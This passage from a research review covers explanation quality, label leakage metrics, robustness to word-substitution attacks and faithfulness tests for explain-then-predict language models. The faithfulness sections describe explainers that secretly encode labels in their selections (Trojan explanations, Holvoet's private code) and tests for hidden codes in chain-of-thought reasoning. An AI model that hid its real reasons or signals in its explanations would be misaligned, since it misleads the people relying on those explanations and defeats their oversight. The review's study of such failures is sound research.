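| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls, correct traces | 40.8 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 45.8 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

Models trained on Wilson mazes did about as well with swapped traces as with correct ones, and models trained on random walls did much better with swapped traces. The advantage extended to types of maze that the models had not trained on, which is a form of robustness to changed data. The researchers report similar results from fine-tuning a pretrained model with 8 billion parameters.

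In a test with 50,000 Wilson mazes, swapping some of the traces hurt accuracy more than swapping all of them. Accuracy fell as the share of swapped traces grew, then recovered as the share approached 100%. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that consistency matters more than correctness in traces. A model can learn to write a trace and ignore it if every trace is unrelated to its maze, but if only some are unrelated, it can't reliably use or ignore them.

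It is less clear why an irrelevant trace is so much better than none. The researchers speculate that the trace acts as extra prompt text that makes a correct answer more likely, whether or not people can make sense of it. Writing a trace also gives the network more computation before it answers. Training a model to write meaningless filler of the same length would help distinguish these possible causes.

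#### The limits of irrelevant traces

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, found no such benefit in arithmetic. The researchers trained models of 124 million parameters on artificial word problems that take up to 15 operations to solve, then tested them on problems in that range and on longer ones. Some models learned from traces of other problems. For others, the researchers scrambled the words and symbols in only the first part of each trace. The table shows the accuracy of the final answers in per cent.

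| Traces in training | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| First 75% of sentences scrambled | 83.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| From another problem | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
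| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

The models trained on traces from other problems solved 81.7% of familiar problems, while models that wrote no trace solved 87.6%. Most of the successes were on short problems, which the network can evidently solve without writing out the steps. On longer problems, both kinds of model did little better than always answering zero, which would be right about 15% of the time. So the irrelevant traces did not help here. Mazes and arithmetic differ in many ways, and neither study identifies which difference matters.

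Partly damaged traces were much more useful. Scrambling the first 10% of sentences did no harm, even on problems longer than any in training, although none of the resulting traces passed the checker. With 30% scrambled, accuracy on problems with 15 operations was still about 50 points higher than with no trace. The intact steps evidently helped, and the model could make up for a few missing ones.

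Models trained on the most heavily scrambled traces scored close to 0% on long problems, well below the 15% they would have scored by always answering zero. Puduppully and colleagues report that these models mostly failed to finish their output. This is direct evidence that training on unpredictable text can stop a model from giving any usable answer, as probably happened to T0.

Correct training traces do not guarantee correct reasoning either. When the model trained only on correct traces gave a correct answer, its trace was invalid 0.5% of the time at 15 operations, 7.5% at 20 and 31.6% at 23. At 23 operations, about half of these invalid traces had no visible error in form or arithmetic. Their mistakes, such as using the wrong quantity in a step, appeared only when the checker compared them with the problem. Valmeekam and colleagues found a similar pattern on mazes, where the share of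 correct paths with a valid trace fell from 87.9% on mazes of familiar difficulty to 51.8% on the hardest.

### Which defects matter for robustness

Low-quality explanations can have different defects, with very different effects. A model can learn well from explanations with imperfect wording, a missing step or some errors, as long as they are mostly about the right input. Many of the explanations that Koulakos and colleagues rejected probably had defects like these, so such explanations could plausibly accompany a gain in robustness. That does not support extending their claim to explanations unrelated to the input, which removed most or all of the benefit on every language task where researchers tried them. The maze results are an exception, but there the model produces a path instead of a label, and the follow-up in arithmetic did not reproduce the benefit.

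None of these experiments used word-substitution attacks. An attack on a two-stage pipeline creates a bad explanation at test time, for a predictor trained only on good ones. In the experiments by Kunz and colleagues, bad explanations did the most harm in this situation. Training a predictor only on good explanations therefore does not make the pipeline safe.

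## Which measures of explanation quality go with robustness

Grading explanations by hand is slow, so researchers often score them automatically. If such a score correlated with robustness, a developer could choose a robust explainer without attacking it. Koulakos and colleagues hoped that text scores might serve as a "proxy towards robust NLI models".

### What the text scores compute

BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR and BERTScore all compare a machine-written explanation with one or more explanations that people wrote for the same input, called references.

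BLEU computes the share of the machine's words that also occur in a reference, and the same share for runs of two, three and four words. It multiplies the four shares, takes the fourth root, and lowers the result if the text is shorter than the reference. ROUGE-L, one of several versions of ROUGE, finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. METEOR also matches words that share a stem or are synonyms, and lowers the score when the matched words are scattered.

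BERTScore replaces exact matching with vectors. BERT turns each word into a vector that depends on the words around it, and the program pairs each word with its most similar counterpart in the other text. If *c*ᵢ are the vectors of the machine's text, *r*ⱼ those of the reference, and cos is the similarity of two vectors, then

*P* = average over *i* of maxⱼ cos(*c*ᵢ, *r*ⱼ)

*R* = average over *j* of maxᵢ cos(*c*ᵢ, *r*ⱼ)

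BERTScore = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) tested the BERTScore metric on the outputs of 363 translation and image-captioning systems and found that it agreed with human judgements better than existing metrics did.

Two invented explanations for the truck pair in e-SNLI show what can go wrong. The human reference explanation is "Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is touching it."

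| Explanation | Correct? | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Leaning on a vehicle requires physical contact with it." | Yes | 0 | 0.19 |
| "Man leans over a pickup truck implies that he is driving it." | No | 0.83 | 0.92 |

The correct explanation shares only the words "a" and "it" with the reference, and no two-word sequence, so its BLEU score is zero. METEOR would give some credit for "leaning", and BERTScore for "vehicle" as well. But the false explanation shares 11 of its 12 words with the reference, so both metrics would very probably still score it higher.

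### How far the scores agree with people

When Camburu and colleagues built e-SNLI, they found BLEU unreliable for their task and relied on grading explanations by hand. They trained three models whose explanations were 35%, 50% and 64% correct, and their BLEU scores rose in the same order, at 22.4, 24.1 and 27.6 out of 100. But human explanations, each scored against two others for the same sentence pair, averaged only 22.5, about the same as the worst model. BLEU can evidently rank models that have learned the same phrases, but it gives low scores to good explanations that are worded differently.

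Later studies found much the same. *e-ViL* (2021) compared text scores with human ratings of 3,566 explanations of answers about images. It used rank correlation, which is 1 when two measures put items in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. METEOR and BERTScore correlated best with the ratings, but their highest correlation was 0.293, and on one dataset BLEU and ROUGE had no significant correlation with the ratings. *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* (2022) found that people often approved of explanations with low BLEU scores, and that BERTScore reduced this problem but did not remove it. Researchers still use these scores as stand-ins for plausibility, as Sun did on e-SNLI in 2026.

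### The scores of the four explainers

Koulakos and colleagues scored their four explainers on all these measures and also graded a sample of 100 pairs themselves. The last column of the table shows each pipeline's average accuracy over their eight attack settings, and the last row shows each measure's rank correlation with that average.

| Explainer | Fully correct (%) | BLEU | ROUGE | BERTScore | METEOR | Average accuracy after attack (%) |
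|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 77.17 | 0.3992 | 0.6011 | 0.8744 | 0.5509 | 22.4 |
| BERT | 76.14 | 0.3859 | 0.5885 | 0.8707 | 0.5332 | 21.3 |
| ALBERT | 73.33 | 0.3911 | 0.6005 | 0.8742 | 0.5591 | 18.8 |
| DistilBERT | 72.53 | 0.3719 | 0.5859 | 0.8701 | 0.5393 | 18.7 |
| Rank correlation | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 | – |

Ranking the models by their share of correct explanations gives the same order as ranking them by average robustness. BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore also give this order, except that BERT and ALBERT are swapped. METEOR ranks ALBERT first and BERT last, and its scores are unrelated to robustness here.

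Four systems are too few to establish much here either, since a random ranking of them would reach a correlation of 0.8 or more one time in six. Some of the gaps between scores are also tiny. RoBERTa leads ALBERT by 0.0002 on BERTScore, although ALBERT's pipeline kept 3.6 points less accuracy under attack. The pipelines' label accuracy before any attack also has a correlation of 1.0 with robustness, so on this evidence grading explanations by hand adds nothing to what a developer learns from ordinary test accuracy.

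The paper sets out to correlate the text scores with the manual grades and to recommend the best score. It does not report these correlations or recommend a score, although it concludes that both linguistic quality and human judgements are "strongly correlated" with robustness.

The grading standard was also stricter than the one used for the training data. Koulakos and colleagues required every reason for a contradiction, whereas Camburu and colleagues had accepted a single reason and asked for a full list only for entailment. The explainers therefore lost marks for giving only one reason for a contradiction, although the explanations they were trained on needed only one.

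### Text scores and a stress test

In *Does External Knowledge Help Explainable Natural Language Inference?*, Schuff, Yang and colleagues (2021) provide a second comparison with more models. They trained systems that give an e-SNLI label and an explanation, and ran nine of them on an existing stress test. The test contains sentence pairs with antonyms, numbers, misspellings, added negations and other distractions, so it covers several kinds of robustness but no synonym attacks. They did not correlate the two sets of results, but the correlation can be calculated from their figures.

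| Measure on ordinary e-SNLI pairs | Rank correlation with average stress-test accuracy |
|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.58 |
| BLEURT (a score that a network learned from human ratings) | 0.74 |
| Label accuracy | 0.81 |

Label accuracy again correlates with robustness at least as strongly as any score for the explanations. Two of the nine systems combine the others, so the nine are not independent, and the differences between these correlations may not mean much.

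Two of the systems are the same large GPT-2 model, trained once to write the explanation first and once to write the label first. The studies of fine-tuned models lacked this comparison. The explanation-first version averaged 52.7% on the stress test and the label-first version 59.3%. The explanation-first version did better only on numerical reasoning. It was also 1.8 points less accurate on ordinary pairs and had a lower BLEU score, 21.7 against 26.9. This is evidence against the idea that writing an explanation first makes the label more robust, at least in a single network that still has the full input. But Schuff and colleagues did not train a GPT-2 without explanations, so these results don't show whether explanations helped either version.

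A group of 290 crowdworkers also rated seven systems and e-SNLI's own human explanations. Even the systems furthest apart in BLEU, BLEURT and accuracy did not differ significantly on any rating. The human explanations ranked in the lower half on all four questions, including whether the explanation was correct. These ratings seem too coarse to choose between models, let alone to predict their robustness. Kunz et al. and He et al. similarly found that ratings did not correlate with how useful explanations were to a model.

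### Label leakage

An explanation can also get a good score because it reveals which label it supports, even to someone who hasn't seen the input. Researchers call this label leakage.

Human explanations in e-SNLI usually reveal the label. Koulakos and colleagues' predictor labelled 97.47% of pairs correctly from the explanations alone, and an older network by Camburu and colleagues reached 96.83%. One reason is that a sentence stating how two things are related often settles the label. Another is that the wording follows patterns. *Teach Me to Explain* (2021), a review of explanation datasets, reports that e-SNLI's explanations largely follow templates specific to each label, of which the dataset's creators collected 28. For example, "Just because ... doesn't mean ..." suggests neutral, whatever fills the gaps. Some explanations leave the label open, such as "A woman is a person", which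 can support either entailment or contradiction.

A two-stage pipeline needs explanations that leak the label to the predictor, but this leakage makes explanation quality hard to measure. For example, "The premise contradicts the hypothesis" would let any predictor identify the label without explaining why that label is correct.

#### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposed a score, LAS, that measures how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's label. The observer, called the simulator, is a T5-Base language model that learns to predict that label, *ŷ*, from the input *x* and the explanation *e*. Training randomly withholds *x* or *e* so that the simulator learns to use both.

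1. For each example, record whether the simulator predicts *ŷ* from *x* and *e* together, from *x* alone and from *e* alone, writing 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one.
2. Compute the explanation's gain, which is the result for *x* and *e* together minus the result for *x* alone. It can be 1, 0 or −1.
3. Put the examples that the simulator gets right from *e* alone in a leaking group and the others in a non-leaking group. Average the gain within each group, then take the mean of the two averages:

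LAS = ½ (average gain of leaking explanations + average gain of non-leaking explanations)

The two groups count equally regardless of size, so an explainer cannot raise its score simply by leaking more often. The table gives the results on SNLI, with LAS in percentage points.

| Source of the explanation | LAS | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.31 | – |
| One network, explanation written for the label it chose | 4.34 | 19.41 |
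| One network, label and explanation produced separately | −15.83 | 19.54 |
| Explanation first, then a label from input and explanation | 0.55 | 19.96 |
| One explanation per possible label, then a choice among them | 6.74 | 20.94 |

The four kinds of model differ little in BLEU, but their LAS scores span more than 22 points. A negative LAS score means that the explanations misled the simulator more often than they helped it.

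The ranking is a reason not to use LAS as a sign of robustness. The model that explains a label it has already chosen matches the human score, although its explanation cannot have influenced that label. The model that explains first scores close to zero. An explanation scores well on LAS if it informs an observer, and a model can write such an explanation without using it to choose a label.

The equal weighting also has a drawback. Hase and colleagues estimate that about 97% of human explanations in e-SNLI leak, so the remaining 3% determine half of the score. Some models' scores have wide margins of error, such as plus or minus 4.53 points for the highest score in the table.

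The researchers checked LAS by acting as the simulator themselves on 600 examples. They agreed fairly well with T5 on leakage (a rank correlation of 0.53) but less well on the gain from the explanations (0.29). They also collected 902 ratings from crowdworkers, which did not correlate with LAS. The best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the label, so raters may partly be rewarding explanations that state an answer.

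#### RORA

LAS cannot be computed when every explanation leaks, because the non-leaking group is empty and has no average. In *RORA*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) instead tried to make the evaluating model ignore the leaking words.

1. Train a very small model to predict the label from the explanation alone. A small model tends to rely on shortcuts, so the words that influence it most are probably the leaking ones.
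2. Have another model rewrite only those words, once for each possible label. The rewritten words then no longer reliably go with the right label.
3. Train an evaluator on all the versions together, with a penalty that pushes it towards features that work equally well in every version.

The score is how much the explanation raises the evaluator's confidence in the right label, *y*, compared with a model that has only the input:

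RORA = average of [log *p*(*y* | *x*, *e*) − log *p*(*y* | *x*)]

Jiang and colleagues tested RORA on yes-or-no questions that require several facts. One question is whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. Its human-written explanation is that Norris is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses. The researchers also made versions of each explanation that leaked the answer. The table compares RORA with LAS and with Rationale Quality, which *REV* (2022) describes as a variant that uses the correct label instead of the model's and does not adjust for leakage.

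| Explanation | RORA | Rationale Quality | LAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human facts | 0.115 | 0.138 | 0.024 |
| Human facts plus "The answer is True" or its opposite | 0.119 | 0.406 | Undefined |
| Question and answer turned into a statement | 0.043 | 0.376 | 0.131 |
| The answer alone | 0.038 | 0.406 | Undefined |

Only RORA gives the facts about the same score with and without the added answer and scores both well above the empty explanations. Its scores for single explanations correlated at about 0.36 with human ratings, compared with 0.05 for the score that *REV* proposes. But the raters judged how much new information an explanation adds beyond the question and the answer, which is what RORA tries to measure, so their ratings might have agreed less with RORA if they had been asked to judge something else. Jiang and colleagues also note that RORA does not check whether an explanation is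 factual or consistent.

No published work tests LAS or RORA against attacks on explain-then-predict models. RORA seems a poor fit for these two-stage models because it discounts the words that give away the label, and the predictor depends on those words. When an attack made an explainer write "An old fella is not a man", the word "not" did much to change the label. RORA could therefore miss the models' main weakness.

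### Explanation quality on 19 unfamiliar datasets

*Self-Rationalization in the Wild* (2025) is the largest study comparing explanation quality with accuracy on changed data. Yang, Glockner and colleagues trained about 700 models and tested them on 19 datasets not used in training: nine for natural language inference, six for fact-checking, and four for detecting claims in a summary that its source does not support.

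The researchers used two base models, T5-Large and OLMo-7B, and two datasets with explanations, e-SNLI and e-FEVER. e-FEVER is a fact-checking dataset whose explanations GPT-3 wrote. They trained some models on a whole dataset and others on 1 to 128 examples per label, which they picked at random or with selection methods. All the models gave the label before the explanation.

Most of the 19 datasets have no human explanations to compare against, so Yang and colleagues used the Acceptability score, which comes from an 11-billion-parameter model trained on human judgements of explanations. The model receives the premise, the hypothesis, the correct label and the explanation, and estimates the chance that a person would accept the explanation. As a check, 468 crowdworkers rated 1,560 explanations from 13 of the models. The score's rank correlation with their ratings was 0.484, higher than for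 any of the three other automatic judges compared.

Across the models, higher Acceptability usually went with more accurate labels. Yang and colleagues present this as a new perspective on the supposed trade-off between performance and explainability. But part of the link arises because the score measures how well an explanation justifies the correct label, even when the model predicted a different one. If a model wrongly answers "neutral" and explains that answer well, the explanation scores low because it doesn't justify "contradiction", the correct label. A model that makes more mistakes therefore tends to get a lower Acceptability score even if it explains every answer equally well. The human ratings avoid this problem because the sample contained only correctly labelled cases, but for the same reason they cannot show whether good explanations go with correct labels.

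Four models that the researchers examined in detail show that explanation quality can be only loosely linked to robustness. The table gives macro F1, an accuracy measure that counts each label equally, and Acceptability, both out of 100. HANS tests whether models predict entailment whenever two sentences share their words.

| Model and training data | F1, all 19 | Acceptability, all 19 | F1, HANS | Acceptability, HANS |
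|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Large, all of e-SNLI | 56.3 | 34.3 | 58.2 | 38.6 |
| T5-Large, all of e-FEVER | 56.9 | 19.1 | 43.3 | 27.6 |
| OLMo-7B, 128 per label from e-SNLI | 55.7 | 30.3 | 51.7 | 24.0 |
| OLMo-7B, 128 per label from e-FEVER | 63.2 | 30.7 | 65.9 | 27.8 |

Across all 19 datasets, the two T5 models predict labels about equally well, but their explanation scores differ by 15 points. The two OLMo models differ by 7.5 points in label score, although their explanations are about equally good. On HANS, the two models trained on e-FEVER have almost the same Acceptability, but their F1 scores differ by nearly 23 points.

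The choice of training dataset affected robustness more than the method of selecting examples from it. In the samples used to train the OLMo models, e-SNLI's explanations had an average Acceptability of 67 and e-FEVER's only 39, yet the e-FEVER model was more accurate on unfamiliar data. This does not show that poor explanations help, because the datasets also differ in topic and length. The Acceptability model was also trained on explanations of SNLI pairs, so it may give higher scores to e-SNLI's style.

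Some of the selection methods test the effect of explanation quality more directly, by removing training examples whose explanations an automatic judge rated poorly. This raised the Acceptability of the explanations written after training but had only slight effects on the models' labels. In one further test with OLMo, Themis replaced the usual judge. The new model's Acceptability was about the same (30.3 against 30.7), but its F1 was 58.2 instead of 63.2. Better explanations in training did not reliably make labels more robust, at least in models that choose the label first.

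### Could any measure replace a robustness test?

None of these measures is a good substitute for testing robustness directly. The share of fully correct explanations predicts robustness best, but the evidence comes from four pipelines, and their ordinary label accuracy predicted robustness equally well.

A more basic obstacle is that the quality scores for pipelines in these studies describe explanations of unaltered inputs, while an attack succeeds through the explanation of an altered one. The explanation that the pipeline gave before the "fella" attack was true and led to the right label, so no grade for it could have warned a developer. Someone would have to score the explanations again after the attack, which would already have measured robustness directly. The attack also takes less human work, since TextFooler runs on its own and a reliable grade still requires a person.

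Explanation scores also cannot be used to decide whether a model should explain at all, because an ordinary classifier writes no explanations. Label accuracy is not enough to decide this either, because Koulakos and colleagues' baseline was more accurate than every pipeline before the attacks but not after them. Grading explanations is more useful after an attack has succeeded, when it can show whether the explainer wrote something false or the predictor misread a sound explanation.

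## How faithfulness is tested, and what the tests find

The explanation of an explain-then-predict model is faithful only if it affects the label and gives the explainer's actual reasons for writing it. A two-stage pipeline ensures that the explanation affects the label by hiding the input from the predictor. It does not ensure that the reasons are the actual ones, since the explainer can still react to the word "nobody" and then write about a violinist.

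Withholding the input from the predictor secures one link but lowers accuracy on some tasks. Wiegreffe and colleagues gave human explanations to two predictors, one of which also received the input. The input added only 1.05 points of accuracy on e-SNLI, but 5.6 and 12.2 points on two versions of a common-sense dataset. Many models therefore give the predictor the input too, which leaves both links uncertain.

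*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) points out that the real process behind a language model's prediction is usually unknown, which makes either link hard to test.

### Explainers that choose the label themselves

In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg describe two ways in which the explainer of a selecting model can make the decision that the predictor is supposed to make. In a "Trojan explanation", the explainer encodes the label in a feature of the selection that readers would not think to check, such as its position, length or number of commas, and the predictor decodes the label without using what the words mean. A "dominant selector" decides from one part of the text and passes on another part that will lead the predictor to the same label. For example, given the invented film review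 "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short", the explainer could treat "Iran" as a sign of a negative review and then select "disappointed". Readers would find the selection convincing and never learn that the decision was based on "Iran".

To test whether selections carry such signals, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a network to predict a model's label from only the positions of the selected words. For the design from *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, the network was correct on 69.1% of film reviews (chance is 50%) and 41.4% of news articles (chance is 25%). For a design that trains its two parts separately, it was correct on 54.2% and 35.4%. The researchers acknowledge that the predictors may not have used these signals. Position could also correlate with the label for reasons other than signalling, for example if negative reviewers tend to leave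 their verdict until the end.

Holvoet (2025), in *Investigating Unfaithful Behavior in Neural Rationale Models*, a master's thesis from Delft, provides stronger evidence and a formal measure. Let *z* be the explainer's mask for the input *x*, *C* the predictor trained with that explainer, and *C*\* a predictor trained independently on complete texts. The degree of unfaithfulness is

*u* = accuracy of *C*(*z* ⊙ *x*) − accuracy of *C*\*(*z* ⊙ *x*)

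If the selected words are good evidence, *C*\* should also be able to predict the label from them. If only *C* can, the explainer has probably learned to encode the label in its choice of words, and *C* has learned to decode it.

Holvoet tested the VIB design on FEVER, a fact-checking task on which the design had kept most of its accuracy when Chen and colleagues added distracting text. A BERT classifier that received only the passages scored 56% on the test set, so the task is nearly impossible without the claim. Holvoet then penalised the explainer for selecting any word of the claim. Among the models that selected a tenth of the text, the best one selected no words from the claim and still labelled 80% of the test examples correctly. On the validation set, it scored 82%, while the independent predictor scored 49% with the same selections, so *u* was 0.33. The explainer must have compared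 the claim with the passage and passed on the result through its selections.

Holvoet could not decipher the code, but part of it may be simple. For the claim "Harris Jayaraj is Indian", one explainer selected "Harris", "Jayaraj", "Indian" and "Telugu" from the passage. If the explainer tends to select words that match the claim when the passage supports it, the predictor could learn to recognise that pattern.

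The penalty forced the explainers to avoid the claim, but some avoided it even without the penalty. Depending on the random starting values, unpenalised models selected between 2% and 94% of the claim, and some that selected only 2% to 4% still scored 75% to 77% on the test set. Holvoet reduced the problem with another loss term, which keeps the predictor's output close to the independent predictor's. This lowered the average *u* from 0.21 to 0.08 for models that select a tenth of the text. Some of that drop was to be expected because the loss term targets almost the same quantity that *u* measures. The independent predictor might also do badly partly because it had never trained on fragments. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, *u* was never above 0.11 in the reported results.

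A private code can develop only if training lets the predictor adapt to its explainer. Koulakos and colleagues trained their predictor only on human explanations, so no such code could have developed in their pipelines. The predictor could still have learned to infer the label from an explanation's wording, because human explanations in e-SNLI already follow templates that reveal the label.

### NILE: one explanation for each label

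Kumar and Talukdar designed *NILE* to deal with these templates, which let a predictor choose the label from an explanation's form alone.

1. Three GPT-2 explainers each write an explanation for the same sentence pair, one arguing for entailment, one for contradiction and one for neutral.
2. A RoBERTa predictor receives the pair with each explanation and scores how well they fit.
3. The label whose explanation scores highest is the prediction.

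Every label now has an explanation in its own typical form, so form alone cannot reveal the answer. But the predictor can still ignore an explanation's content. Once it has identified an explanation as the entailment type, it can predict from the pair alone whether the label is entailment. Kumar and Talukdar therefore added training examples in which the predictor has to score the right explanation above explanations of the same type from other pairs.

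The table gives accuracy on SNLI's development set, in per cent, for the version of NILE that scores each explanation separately.

| What the predictor receives | Without the added examples | With the added examples |
|---|---|---|
| The pair and its explanations | 91.6 | 91.3 |
| The pair only | 33.8 | 33.8 |
| The explanations only | 69.4 | 46.1 |
| The pair and explanations of the same types from other pairs | 88.1 | 35.3 |

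Deleting the explanations, a standard test of faithfulness, made both models guess. When the explanations were swapped instead, the model without the added examples lost only 3.5 points, so it needed to know which label each explanation supported but hardly used the rest. Deletion alone would have wrongly suggested that both models relied on more than the label.

With the added examples, the explanation's content clearly affects the label. This is not very surprising, since the model learned from those examples to reject the kind of mismatch that the test creates. The test also does not show that each explainer wrote its sentence for the stated reason. The label's stronger dependence on the explanation did not help on MNLI, the more varied inference dataset. After training on SNLI, the model scored 72.9% on MNLI with the added examples and 74.8% without them. A RoBERTa classifier that chose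 its label without explanations scored 79.3%, and a conventional two-stage pipeline scored 56.1%.

### Noise and shared words

A label-first model can't be tested by swapping explanations, because it writes the explanation after the label. Wiegreffe and colleagues used a T5 model that writes both to test whether the label and explanation at least depend on the same things.

In the first of their two tests, they added random noise to the vectors that represent the input words, and increased it in steps. At each step, they counted how many labels changed and measured how much the explanations helped another model find the right answer. The labels and explanations broke down together. If one had broken down well before the other, the two could not have been closely connected. For common-sense questions, the labels deteriorated most between noise variances of 15 and 20, and the explanations were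 least useful at 20.

This test is easy to pass. At a noise level of 20, the model no longer wrote a usable answer to the researchers' sample question about eating a hamburger with friends, and at 25 it produced mostly quotation marks. Noise that strong would probably ruin both the label and the explanation even if the two were unrelated.

In the other, more specific test, the researchers used the network's gradients to find the words that most affected the explanation, hid the top 10%, 20% or 30% of them, and retrained the model. Label accuracy fell further than when they hid random words. Hiding the words that mattered most for the label likewise damaged the explanations. So the label and explanation depend on some of the same words, but the model could use those words differently for each. In the earlier example of the violinist, a model might need "nobody" both to choose contradiction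 and to write that the stage cannot be empty, without comparing the sentences. Wiegreffe and colleagues describe both properties as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

### Searching for contradictions

A model is flawed if it explains one answer with "Snowboarding is done outside" and another with "Snowboarding is not done outside". Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, searched for such contradictions in the original two-stage pipeline for e-SNLI.

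1. Train a network in the reverse direction, so that it receives a premise and an explanation and writes a hypothesis to match.
2. Take an explanation that the pipeline has written and turn it into a contradictory one, by deleting "not" or by moving its content into another label's template. "One cannot eat and sleep simultaneously" becomes "Eat implies sleep".
3. Have the reverse network write a hypothesis for the contradictory explanation.
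4. Give that hypothesis to the pipeline, with the original premise, and check whether it writes exactly the contradictory explanation.

The search began with the 9,824 SNLI test pairs and found 540 distinct pairs of contradictory explanations. In a sample of 100, people judged 82% of the new hypotheses realistic. Applied to all 540 pairs, that share leaves about 443, a success rate of 4.51%. This rate is a lower limit because the search was simple and counted only exact matches. Three attempts to find contradictions by hand had failed.

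A contradiction does not prove that an explanation is unfaithful. The snowboarding explanations came from the hypotheses "A guy is outside in the snow" and "The guy is outside", which the pipeline labelled entailment and contradiction. It may actually have connected snowboarding with being outside in one case and not in the other. If so, both explanations faithfully report unreliable processing. A model could also pass the test by giving the same false reason every time. Camburu and colleagues conclude only that either an explanation or the decision process is at fault. In this pipeline the label depends on the explanation alone, so a fault in the explanation usually affects the label too.

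### Inserting a word that changes the label

If adding one word changes the predicted label, a faithful explanation of the new label should mention that word. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) built a test on this idea in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*. For each input, they inserted random adjectives or adverbs at four positions. They also tried insertions from a network trained to change the label. They counted an explanation as unfaithful if the label changed and the explanation contained none of the inserted words. In one case, adding "blue" before "suit" in the hypothesis changed the label from neutral to contradiction, and the model's explanation was "A man is not a tall person".

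They tested four T5-based designs on e-SNLI and two common-sense datasets. The table gives the percentage of all test inputs for which they found an unfaithful explanation.

| Design | e-SNLI | CoS-E | ComVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, explanation written for the label it chose | 31.1 | 48.6 | 42.9 |
| One network, label and explanation produced separately | 34.6 | 51.1 | 48.2 |
| Explanation first, then a label from input and explanation | 35.6 | 59.0 | 48.7 |
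| One explanation per possible label, then a choice among them | 37.0 | 52.0 | 51.9 |

Explaining first did not make the explanations more faithful by this measure. The model that chose a label and then explained it did slightly better on all three datasets. Hase and colleagues compared the same four designs using LAS, their measure of how much an explanation helps an observer. The design that writes one explanation per label scored best on LAS, but it has the highest failure rate on two of the datasets in this test.

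The percentages cover only explanations of labels that an insertion had changed, and they would rise if the researchers tried more insertions, so they do not estimate how many explanations are unfaithful overall. An inserted word can also change the label indirectly, by shifting the model's attention to something else in the sentence, in which case an explanation that leaves out the word may be accurate.

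Atanasova and colleagues also tested whether the reasons in an explanation are enough to reproduce the label. They took explanations that follow a template, such as "X is the same as Y", and gave the model X and Y as a new premise and hypothesis. One explanation for a neutral label was "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat". Given "People are talking" and "They are having a chat", the model predicted entailment instead. The label changed for 7.7% to 9.7% of all e-SNLI inputs, or roughly a fifth of those for which the researchers could build a new pair. The new pairs are shorter than the originals and lack their context, so the unfamiliar input may have caused some of the changes.

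#### Long explanations can pass by mentioning everything

A model could pass the insertion test every time by repeating its whole input as the explanation. Siegel and colleagues therefore measure whether explanations mention inserted words more often when those words change the label. Their score, phi-CCT, is the correlation between whether the inserted word changed the label and whether the explanation mentions it.

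Suppose 20 of 100 inserted words change the label. If the explanations mention 15 of those 20 words and 20 of the other 80, the correlation between mentioning a word and that word changing the label is 0.42. Explanations that repeat everything mention all 100 words, so they get a perfect score on the original test but show no correlation.

The researchers tested 62 models from eight families, with 500 million to 72 billion parameters. Half were pretrained models that imitated human explanations from the prompt, and half were versions trained to follow instructions. The researchers used 20,000 insertions per dataset and kept only the most natural 5% of candidates. Within each family, larger models produced more faithful explanations by this measure.

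Instruction training made no consistent difference. The pretrained models scored higher on e-SNLI, and the instruction-trained models scored higher on ECQA, a set of common-sense questions. Explanation length seems to account for much of this. The models that wrote longer explanations mentioned more of the words that mattered and also more of the words that didn't. Asking a model to be concise or comprehensive similarly changed how many of both it mentioned, without clearly improving the balance between the two.

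This test still depends on matching words. An explanation counts as mentioning the inserted word even if it calls the word irrelevant, but not if it uses a synonym. If the input already contains a sufficient reason for the label, inserting a second one changes nothing, even if the model uses it. Siegel and colleagues also raise the possibility that people and models solve these tasks in similar ways. If so, a model trained only to sound plausible would often be faithful by coincidence, and might become unfaithful on tasks where people would reject its real reasons.

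### Editing the reasoning

When a language model reasons before answering, researchers can directly test how the explanation affects the label by changing the reasoning and letting the model answer again. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested four kinds of change with a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions.

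- They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer.
- They had another model put a mistake into one sentence, and then let the tested model continue from there.
- They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots.
- They had a model reword the beginning of the reasoning and continued from the new version.

The results varied greatly between tasks. On algebra problems, reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time, compared with less than 10% on three sets of science questions. In one algebra problem, which requires taking 24% of 30%, the mistake added to the written steps changed 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%.

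Dots did not improve accuracy, so the model did not benefit from extra text alone. Rewording also made little difference, which is evidence against a code hidden in the phrasing, like the one Holvoet found in selections.

An answer that stays the same after these changes is harder to interpret. The model may not have used the reasoning, or it may have corrected the mistake in the sentences it wrote next. Reasoning can also be accurate but unnecessary, if the model would have reached the same answer by the same steps without writing them down. A changed answer shows that the model used the text, but not that the text contains all its reasons. Lanham and colleagues therefore treat each test as ruling out one kind of failure.

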